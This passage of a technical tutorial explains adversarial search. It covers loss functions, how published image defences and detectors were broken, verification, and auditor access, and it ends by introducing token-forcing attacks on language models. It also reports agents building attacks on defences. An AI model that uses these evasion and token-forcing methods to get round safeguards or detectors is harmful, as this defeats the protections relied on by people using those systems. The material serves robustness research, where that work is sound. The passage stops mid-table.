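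This difference matters when the output is a list of measurements. A depth network estimates the distance of every pixel in a single photograph. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) describes a targeted attack that gives one object's pixels a chosen depth and tries to preserve the rest of the scene. Such an attack could make a car's network place a rider ahead farther away than he is. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) sets similar goals for a whole scene, a class of objects or a single object.

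Suppose an object covering 400 pixels has to move by 10 metres, and the perturbation has shifted some background pixels by 0.1 metres. If every pixel's depth responds equally to the input, MAE gives background and object pixels the same weight in the gradient, so 400 slightly disturbed background pixels can cancel the object's contribution and stop it from moving. With MSE, each object pixel has 100 times the weight of a background pixel, so cancelling the object's contribution would take 40,000 background pixels. MSE therefore tends to move the object but leave small errors everywhere else, while MAE tends to keep the background exact but may leave the object where it was.

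### Absolute error on probabilities

With a softmax output and a one-hot target, MAE turns out to be closely related to cross-entropy. The target's probability should be 1 and falls short by 1 − p_t. The other probabilities should be 0, and together they also amount to 1 − p_t. The summed absolute error is therefore

Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ*| = 2(1 − p_t)

To differentiate this with respect to the logits, we need the derivatives of p_t, which are p_t(1 − p_t) for the target's own logit and −p_t pᵢ for any other logit i. Multiplying both by −2 gives

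- for the target's logit: 2p_t · (p_t − 1)
- for any other logit i: 2p_t · pᵢ

Cross-entropy with the same target is −log p_t, and its derivatives with respect to the logits are p_t − 1 for the target class and pᵢ for each other class. The gradient of the summed absolute error is therefore 2p_t times the gradient of cross-entropy. The rest of the chain rule is the same for both losses, so their gradients with respect to the input differ by the same factor and always point in the same direction.

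The gradients of the summed absolute error and cross-entropy can have very different lengths. At the start of a targeted search, the model often gives the target class a tiny probability, p_t. If p_t is 0.000001, a plain step on the summed absolute error is 500,000 times smaller than a step on cross-entropy, and the search seems to stand still. A larger step size helps only for a while, because the gradient grows with p_t and the steps soon become far too long. Above p_t = 0.5, the absolute error has the longer gradient.

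Squared error on the same probabilities has a different direction. Take three classes with probabilities 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, and make the class with 0.01 the target:

| Loss | Target's logit | Logit of the 0.90 class | Logit of the 0.09 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Summed absolute error | −0.0198 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| Summed squared error | −0.036 | 0.165 | −0.129 |

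Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. With squared error, this raises the logit of the wrong class with probability 0.09 more than three times as fast as the target's. The leading class has the largest squared error that can still fall quickly, and taking probability from it lowers the loss even if that probability goes to another wrong class.

The input gradients of summed absolute error and cross-entropy differ only by the positive factor 2p_t, so they have the same signs. Projected gradient descent with signed steps uses only those signs, so from the same starting point it makes the same moves with either loss. The same is true if each step follows the gradient but is rescaled to a fixed length. With Adam the two searches are only similar, because its running averages combine gradients from different steps, each with a different value of 2p_t. The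 small constant in Adam's denominator also starts to matter once the gradients are as small as the constant.

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) uses the same argument for two-class classifiers, where the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss differ only by a positive factor for each input. Consistent with this, its measurements show that signed steps on either loss cut the score of a quantum support vector machine to 0.033 (1 is perfect), whereas an objective that rewards distance from the original cut it only to 0.501. With more than two classes, the two gradients generally point in different directions, because the cross-entropy gradient includes contributions from all the rival classes.

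The equivalence ends when the target's probability, p_t, is too small for the computer to store. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_t rounds to zero once the target's logit is about 103 below the highest one, and in 16-bit half precision a gap of about 17 is enough. The gradient of the absolute error is then zero, so its sign gives no direction. Cross-entropy still has a derivative of −1 with respect to the target's logit, provided the software computes the loss directly from the logits. That derivative is lost if the software first rounds the probability to zero and then takes its logarithm.

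All of this holds for one-hot targets. If a searcher wants to match a full list of probabilities, like the ten the classifier returned for Anna's "3", the two losses give different directions. For a target of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and an output of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the derivatives with respect to the logits are (−0.3, −0.1, 0.4) for cross-entropy and (−0.24, −0.24, 0.48) for the summed absolute error.

The two losses also differ in which outputs count as a good match. By Pinsker's inequality, the summed absolute error is never more than the square root of twice the KL divergence, so a KL divergence below 0.00005 guarantees a summed absolute error below 0.01. A small summed absolute error doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If the target gives some class a probability of 0.001 and the output gives it a billionth, this adds about 0.001 to the summed absolute error but about 0.014 to the KL divergence.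 The choice of loss depends on whether the output constraint is meant to cover rare classes.

### Seven objectives and a defence that only looked safe

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared losses systematically. Their search minimises the distance from the original image plus c times a function f, which is meant to be zero or negative exactly when the model returns the target label. They tried seven versions of f on handwritten digits, with 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 values of c. In the table below, (a)⁺ stands for a if a is positive and for 0 otherwise, and softplus is a smooth version of it. The random target is an incorrect class chosen at random, and the hardest target is the class that was most difficult to reach for each image. The results are for the version of the search that uses a change of variables to keep pixels in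 range.

| Function f | Success, random target | Mean change (L2) | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy plus a constant | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| (largest rival probability − p_t)⁺ | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| Softplus of the same difference | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| A second logarithmic loss on p_t | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| (logit margin)⁺ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
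| Softplus of the logit margin | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The mean change averages only successful attacks, so the low values for loss functions that often fail come from the easier cases. The exact form of the second logarithmic loss is uncertain because the printed formula, −log(2p_t − 2), takes the logarithm of a negative number.

The function (0.5 − p_t)⁺ is the closest of the seven to MAE. Until p_t reaches 0.5, its gradient is half that of the summed absolute error, and it failed for almost half of the random targets. Carlini and Wagner explain this by the constant c. Near the original image the gradient was about a millionth, so c had to be around a million for the search to move away. Close to an adversarial example the gradient was about a half, and with the same c the search then moved quickly towards the target class regardless of distance. Adam's normalisation doesn't help, because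 it rescales the sum of the two terms without changing their proportion. The equivalence between absolute error and cross-entropy under signed steps therefore no longer holds once the loss includes a second term, such as a distance or a prior.

Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, which they call the worst of the seven. It fits less well there, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit, p_t − 1, is largest in magnitude when p_t is small. In their results, cross-entropy also reached the target every time, though it changed the image 25% more than the logit margin did. The three functions that often failed are all bounded functions of the probabilities, and they flatten where the softmax does.

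They chose the logit margin for their attack and added a floor to it:

f(x) = max( (largest zᵢ with i ≠ t) − z_t , −κ )

With κ = 0, the search can stop once the target class leads. A larger κ requires the target to lead by κ, which produces inputs that the model misclassifies with more confidence. These inputs also work better on other models. Once κ reached about 20, nearly all examples transferred between two digit classifiers trained on separate halves of the data.

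The main purpose of the comparison was to test defensive distillation, a defence that reportedly reduced the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with a softmax that first divides every logit by a temperature T, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first network's probabilities, again at temperature T. The defender uses the second network at temperature 1. This network has learned to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division, so the softmax saturates without it. The sum of the sizes of the ten logits averaged 482 in the distilled network, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary one. Most of the probabilities were so close to 0 that 32-bit arithmetic rounded both them and the gradient to exactly 0.

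Box-constrained L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, stopped at once because the computed gradient was zero. Carlini and Wagner got it working again by using a loss based on logits, and they note that dividing the logits by the temperature T before the softmax would also have worked. Their own attack reached the target class for every image on the distilled networks, but it needed larger changes than on ordinary networks, 2.2 instead of 1.76 for digits and 0.60 instead of 0.33 for CIFAR-10 photographs. When they varied the temperature from 1 to 100, its correlation with the size of the change needed was only −0.05.

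Distillation had barely moved the adversarial examples, but it had kept attacks that used one family of losses from finding them. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the logits had been divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they don't know why.

### Rivals that take turns

The logit margin can make an attack alternate between rival classes, because its derivative involves only the target and the leading rival. Lowering the leader can let another class move up, and the next step then lowers that one while the first recovers. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CIFAR-10 in which two wrong classes alternated in the lead until the attack ran out of steps. This was common on models trained to resist attacks. For 226 of 512 images on one such model, the prediction returned to the same class at least ten times at some perturbation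 budget. On another model, this happened for 265 of 512.

Their alternative, the Minimal Difference loss, adds up the lead of every class that is ahead of the target:

L = Σᵢ (zᵢ + δ − z_t)⁺

The tiny constant δ keeps the loss positive when a rival is exactly level with the target. Every class that is ahead has a derivative of 1, and every class that is behind has a derivative of 0. Suppose the target's logit is 2 and its rivals have 5, 4.9 and 1:

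| Loss | Target | Rival at 5 | Rival at 4.9 | Rival at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal Difference | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.975 | 0.507 | 0.459 | 0.009 |
| Summed absolute error | −0.049 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |

Lin and colleagues tested the loss with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes. With this loss, Auto-PGD found on average between 0.5% and 12.3% more adversarial examples than with other losses, depending on the dataset and the model. The prediction also switched back to the same class less often, which supports their explanation.

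Cross-entropy also lowers both leading rivals, in almost the same proportion as Minimal Difference. Yet the margin was the best of the three established losses on six of the seven CIFAR-10 models and on the ImageNet model, which suggests that alternation between rivals isn't the only problem, since cross-entropy should then have done better. The third loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), divides the gap between the correct label's logit and the target's by the spread among the highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defence can't flatten it the way distillation flattened the softmax. But a search that starts from noise has no correct label to use in the formula.

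### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds that cross-entropy, the standard loss, can make a model look much safer than it is. One reason is that a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the model gives the correct label a probability of 30.25% and still predicts it, because no other class has a higher probability. In the second, the correct label has a probability of 34.74%, but the model predicts another class with a higher one. Cross-entropy is higher for the first version (1.196) than for the second (1.057), so an untargeted search that maximises it may select the failed attack over the successful one.

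Rounding is another reason, and it mainly affects untargeted search. An untargeted search raises −log p_y, where y is the correct label, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the correct label's logit is p_y − 1. This is almost zero when the model is confident and correct, as it is at the start of most untargeted searches. A targeted search on cross-entropy instead has its strongest gradient at the start.

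Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse these rounding errors and correct them by rescaling. Before each step, they divide all the logits by the gap between the highest two and then compute cross-entropy, treating the gap as a constant when differentiating. The top two logits are then exactly 1 apart, so the softmax can't saturate. In a two-class model, for example, the leading probability would always be 0.73. An improved version, T-MIFPE, multiplies the rescaled logits by a further factor, which it recalculates at each step to minimise the worst-case rounding error.

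The comparison ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with each loss. The table below shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each of three defended models still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column is the published result of AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that takes at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
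|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The neural level sets model classifies 81.30% of the unaltered images correctly. Cross-entropy lowered that accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, while AutoAttack lowered it by more than 41, so cross-entropy missed nearly all of the images that can be attacked, much as earlier attacks had on distilled networks. This model is an exception. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models tested with a limit on the change to each pixel, T-MIFPE improved on cross-entropy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The logit margin beat cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 models and did slightly worse on the other three. On the MMA model, every loss in the table left the accuracy at least seven points too high,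 so a better loss did not remove the need to try several attacks. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so differences of a few hundredths of a point between losses mean little.

The relation between absolute error and cross-entropy also changes when one input has many outputs to satisfy. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, attacked segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. They used a family of losses with a parameter, here written r to keep it apart from the target distribution q:

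L_r(p) = (1 − p^(1−r)) / (1 − r)

Here p is the probability of the correct class at one pixel. When r = 0, the loss is 1 − p, which is half the summed absolute error. As r approaches 1, the loss approaches cross-entropy. The gradient is p^(1−r) times that of cross-entropy. When r = 0, this factor is p, which agrees with the factor 2p_t derived above because the summed absolute error is twice this loss.

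For a single classification, a signed step would discard this factor. When a model classifies thousands of pixels, each pixel has its own factor, and the attack adds up their gradients before taking the sign. Pixels with a large factor can then determine the sign of the sum, so the two losses lead to different steps. In an untargeted attack, cross-entropy has its strongest gradient at pixels where p is close to 0, which the model already gets wrong. The gradient of 1 − p is weak at those pixels and strongest around p = 0.5, where the prediction is still uncertain.

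The table gives the percentage of pixels still classified correctly after 300 steps, for models trained to resist attacks. The column for the best fixed r uses the best of six values from −3 to 1.

| Dataset | Budget per pixel value | Cross-entropy | 1 − p | Best fixed r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25/255 | 72.3% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Cityscapes | 1/255 | 17.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.8% |
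| Pascal VOC | 12/255 | 52.4% | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| ADE20K | 4/255 | 57.1% | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| ADE20K | 12/255 | 20.3% | 10.2% | 9.8% |

Absolute error was the stronger loss in all nine settings that Matyasko and colleagues tested, including the three left out here. On Pascal VOC and ADE20K, its advantage was small at the smallest budget and grew with the budget. No fixed value of r was best in every setting. Their final attack raises r from −2 to 1 during the search, so the loss first focuses on the pixels the model classifies with the most confidence and ends as cross-entropy. This attack had the best average rank among six attacks over 21 settings.

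This advantage would probably not carry over to a targeted search, where p is the probability of the class the searcher wants at each pixel. The pixels furthest from their target have the smallest p, and absolute error gives them almost no weight, whereas cross-entropy gives them the most. The searcher therefore has good reason to start with cross-entropy when every pixel has to reach a chosen class, even with signed steps.

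## When the search fails and what that shows

Finding an input that produces the target output proves that the model can produce it, however the input was found, and anyone can check this by running the model on that input once. A failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists, because a different search might find one.

A small network shows the difference between a failed search and an unreachable target. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units that receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and an output that adds the units together, so f(x) = |x₁ − x₂|. If a search starts at (0.5, 0.5), both units are off and the gradient is zero, so the input never changes. Searches for the outputs 0.8 and 1.5 therefore both fail from there. But (0.9, 0.1) produces 0.8, while no permitted input produces 1.5, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Both searches fail in the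 same way, so neither failure shows whether the target was reachable.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence against adversarial examples, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. In practice, designers run some attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. That share is an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack, and a better search can only lower it.

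### Five ways to fail

Gradient masking occurs when a model has no useful gradients for building adversarial examples. The simplest case is a flat region, as in the tiny network or in the distilled networks whose softmax had saturated. The gradient there is close to zero, so the input hardly moves. Computing the loss from the logits often helps, as does starting from a different point.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long computation before the classifier, for example a loop that cleans the image in many small steps. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains, and if each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Athalye and Wagner's group avoids this with a change of variables, x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning loop leaves unchanged. The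 search can then adjust z without differentiating the loop.

A loss can also be flat almost everywhere but jump at many points. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a network whose designers had replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1% could move the loss from one plateau to another, so the gradient described only the plateau at the current input. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the slope at each step over 20,000 random points around the image. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0%, compared with the 13.1% the designers had reported. For a version trained on adversarial examples, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

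Non-differentiable steps block the gradient differently. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. The classifier receives 0.6 whether a pixel is at 0.62 or 0.63, so the derivative there is zero, but moving the pixel to 0.66 changes the classifier's input to 0.7. A zero or missing derivative in a model that responds to larger changes is the symptom of this problem. Athalye and colleagues round as usual on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they treat rounding as a function that returns its input unchanged. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the search may need more steps. Using the smooth substitute on both passes worked much worse, or not at all, against the defences where they tried it.

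Some of these obstacles are accidental. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined ended with log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but gives unstable gradients in floating-point arithmetic. Removing that operation was enough to break the defence.

Randomness inside the model makes the same input return different outputs, and a gradient from one run may point somewhere useless on the next. The usual remedy, Expectation over Transformation, averages over k runs at every step:

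∇L(x) ≈ (1/k) Σᵣ ∇Lᵣ(x)

Here Lᵣ is the loss on random run r. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them reduces the noise in the gradient to about a third. Randomness can also hurt the defender. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier whose scores varied so much that it mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, submitting the same image 14 times gives a better than even chance of at least one error.

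Searches also commonly fail because they use too few steps or restarts. In these cases, the loss is still falling when the run ends, or runs from different starting points finish far apart. The original evaluation of the k-largest defence used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although restarts often lower the measured accuracy by 10% or more. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as the search needed to settle. They also advise combining attacks image by image. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, averaging their results gives an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 0%.

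Finally, the loss may not match the goal. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if better values always mean a stronger attack, which untargeted cross-entropy doesn't guarantee. The symptom is that the loss improves but the output still doesn't meet the constraint. Even a perfect optimiser can't fix this, so the searcher needs a different loss.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box security but did not prove it mathematically. The nine included a detection method that its designers had not proposed as a defence. Each attack had to keep to the budget and type of access that the original paper allowed. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the group's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The attacks defeated six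 of these seven completely and one partially.

| Defence | What it does | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each brightness into a row of ones and zeros | non-differentiable | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | non-differentiable, some random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | non-differentiable | 5% |
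| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off hidden units at random | random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar generated one | long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on adversarial examples | none | 47% |
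| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on examples built for an earlier model | none | 15% |

The budgets and datasets differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The two defences in the last rows were as robust as their designers had claimed.

Two searches can give very different results against the same defense, as they did with thermometer encoding. With ten levels, this encoding turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000, and small changes in brightness leave the code the same. Its designers built a special attack for such codes, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0% within the same budget. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the reported accuracy was 80%, but their attack reduced it to 30%. That is below the 47% for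 adversarial training alone, probably because the network had trained against the weaker attack.

The random resizing defence's designers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random transformations reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew five warning signs that a search has failed for reasons of its own:

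- One gradient step does better than many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each of them contradicts something that must be true of a competent search. For example, somebody with the weights can also run any black-box attack. With a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search can also turn every image into the same grey square, and the classifier can give that square only one label.

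Many researchers went on to assume that a defence was sound if it showed none of the five signs on the list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases of masking, a possibility Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged. Passing the checklist means that a search for signs of masking found none, and like other failed searches, it doesn't prove that there was nothing to find.

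### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried harder

An adaptive attack is one built after a defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They wanted to know whether this change had produced better defences, so they selected thirteen from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. They report on all thirteen, whatever the outcome.

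All thirteen defences were much less accurate than their designers had reported. The successful attacks needed no new technique and were usually simpler than those in the original papers. In seven cases it helped to attack the whole defence, or something close to it, instead of a part. The original loss was inconsistent in five cases, and the attack needed a different optimiser or better settings in five. Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their attacks with all the designers, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

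One of the thirteen, a detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019 as *The Odds are Odd*, bears closely on matching an output vector. It is based on the premise that adversarial examples are less robust to random noise than natural images are. For the predicted class y and every other class i, the detector measures the lead z_y − z_i on the image, then the average lead on noisy copies. It rejects the image if the average lead over any other class is too far below the original lead.

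The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 4, but they show why ordinary attacks get caught.

| Input | Lead on the image | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Found by projected gradient descent | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Found by a search for the smallest change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| Found by matching a natural image's logits | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Projected gradient descent keeps raising the wrong class's score and ends with an abnormally large lead over the other classes. A search for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily moves the image back across. Roth and colleagues had also tried projected gradient descent with averaging over the noise. The lead then held up better under noise but was still too large, and the detector still caught most of the images.

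Tramèr and colleagues changed the target. They took a natural image x_t from another class, recorded its logits, and searched within the budget of 8/255 for an input x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This loss is the squared error on a complete output vector. The classifier mislabelled every input the search found, and the detector caught only 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% Roth and colleagues reported. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. It did worse because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many natural images. When the search also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged natural images more often than adversarial ones.

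The detector treats a normal-looking response as evidence of a natural input. Such a response is a condition on the outputs, so a search can satisfy it while keeping the picture within 8/255 of the original. However, Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work less well on adversarially trained networks, where earlier research had found it hard to reproduce another image's logits.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

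Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this conclusion with agents, language models that can write and run code. They started with 612,495 papers and ended with 51 implementations of published defences that they could still run. They added 24 defences that Carlini and Alex Kurakin had rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course in 2020. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and it succeeds if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

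The agents worked on each defence in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful on the published code, got 31 of the 51 defences to take an image and return probabilities. It made 22 of them differentiable, found a useful single gradient step for 13, and completed a multi-step attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came before any gradient was involved. No model succeeded on any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures did involve gradients. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that just summed the pixels. When the gradients were obfuscated, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

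Scores rose within months. The conference version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these results:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models perform almost equally on the exercises but differ clearly on the published code. All of these models are more than a year old, so the table is a poor guide to what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised algorithms for white-box attacks on language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 published ones. That took a somewhat different skill, because the agents were improving a search whose goal was fixed and easy to score, whereas Tramèr and colleagues spent much of their effort working out what the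 goal should be.

For language models, setting the goal is harder still. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Image attacks used to have a clear criterion, which was to make the model mislabel an image within 8/255 of the original. For language models, researchers ask whether a text is "harmful", which has no formal definition, and they usually let another language model judge. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. Companies may also change their models without notice, so researchers can't be sure of repeating a test.

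Rando and colleagues also report that human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than automated search does. A failed gradient search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Their concerns about how to define and judge a successful attack apply much less to a condition such as "within 0.01 of this vector", which we can check by running the model once.

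### Proving that no input exists

Formal verification can prove that no input in a given region produces a given output, which a failed search can't do. It works with ranges of inputs instead of single points. In the tiny network from the start of this section, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which proves that the network never returns 2.5.

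The same bounds don't rule out an output of 1.5, because they don't account for the two units never being on together. The verifier therefore splits the region by which input is larger. The output is x₁ − x₂ where x₁ is larger, since only the first unit is on there, and x₂ − x₁ where x₂ is larger. Both differences are at most 1, so 1.5 is impossible.

Splitting also makes verification slow. Each unit that could be either on or off within the region can double the number of cases, so 100 such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out most cases early, and related methods bound the whole preimage instead of giving a yes-or-no result. Even so, exact proofs are practical only for networks far smaller than the largest ones that a gradient search can handle. If a verifier stops early with bounds too loose to exclude an output, that doesn't show that any input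 produces it, just as a failed search doesn't show that none does.

A proof also needs an exact statement of the region and the forbidden output, such as "no pixel moves by more than 8/255 and the label changes". Rando and colleagues see little hope of similarly principled defences for language models, where researchers cannot precisely define either the permitted inputs or the forbidden outputs.

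### What auditors may see

An audit that finds nothing wrong is only as informative as the searches the auditor could run. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue this about external audits of AI companies' models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They write that, as far as was publicly known, companies had until then given external auditors of the leading systems little more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with the weights could compute gradients directly instead of estimating them from many queries or using another model's gradients. The auditor could also perturb the model's internal representations, or fine-tune it briefly to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Gradient searches also find prompts that look like nonsense to people, which someone writing test questions would be very unlikely to think of.

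Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access is strongest for image models. They grant that some black-box methods are competitive on language models, and raw gradients can mislead the search even on images, as the k-largest network shows. But an auditor who has the weights can also run black-box attacks, so the extra access never makes the search weaker.

The main objection to white-box audits is that weights and trade secrets could leak, which would harm the developer and might help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. Auditors could run tests through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Or the law could require confidentiality and independence of them, as it does of financial auditors. Casper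 and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk to about what developers already accept from their own employees. But they concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure. Some harmless-looking quantities, such as weights multiplied by the activations that feed into them, might let a recipient reconstruct the weights.

Another reply is that auditors don't need to look inside. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is also about source code, but an auditor who wants gradients needs to be able to compute with the weights, whether or not they see the code.

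*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position in between. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and says that such access carries lower risks than stronger access and gives results that match how the system behaves in use. It does not settle when auditors need more access. Queries may be enough for an auditor who only wants to confirm that a fault exists, since one bad output proves it. The case for giving auditors the weights is much stronger when a developer wants to cite the audit as evidence that a fault is absent.

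## Searching over words instead of pixels

A language model receives text as tokens, and a token can't change by a small amount because each position in the text holds exactly one entry from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 tokens or more. The basic loop changes its input in small steps, so it doesn't work on text unless modified.

The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and every later operation is differentiable, so someone with the weights can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the embeddings. But a small step against that gradient ends at a vector that isn't in the table, so no text produces it. Rounding the vector to the nearest entry usually gives back the original token. Trying every text is also infeasible, because 100,000 possible tokens at each of 20 positions allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

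The search can move through vectors and convert the result into tokens later, or it can keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest which ones to swap. Ciosek and colleagues distinguish embedding-level attacks, which optimise the vectors directly, from token-level attacks, which search among actual strings. The success rates reported earlier for their predicted gradients come from embedding-level attacks, so those inputs can't be typed into a chat window.

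### The token-forcing loss

A search over text needs a target output. The usual choice is a short continuation that the model should write, such as "purple bicycles sing". If the target tokens are t₁ to t_T and x is the text under search, the token-forcing loss is

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the negative log-probability of one target token, given x and the target tokens before it. The model receives the whole target along with x, so one forward pass gives all the terms. Suppose each of the three words is one token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 ≈ 2.53. This is −log 0.08, where 0.08 is the probability that the model writes exactly this phrase. Some implementations divide the loss by the number of tokens, which gives 0.84 here.

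A model that always writes its most probable next token will produce the target once the summed loss is below 0.69. The product of the target tokens' probabilities is then above one half, so each token's probability is also above one half, which makes it the most probable choice.

### Soft inputs and rounding

A soft input is a vector fed to the model in place of a token embedding. Gradient descent can adjust it in any direction, so the loop from the first section works on it unchanged. If the result must be text, the loop has to be modified, because each vector must then be the embedding of an actual token.

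Take an invented model with one input position, two-dimensional embeddings and four tokens. Its loss at the embedding (e₁, e₂) is

L = 10(e₁ − 0.5)² + 0.1(e₂ − 0.5)²

The search starts at the token "stone" and descends to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero.

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) | Loss |
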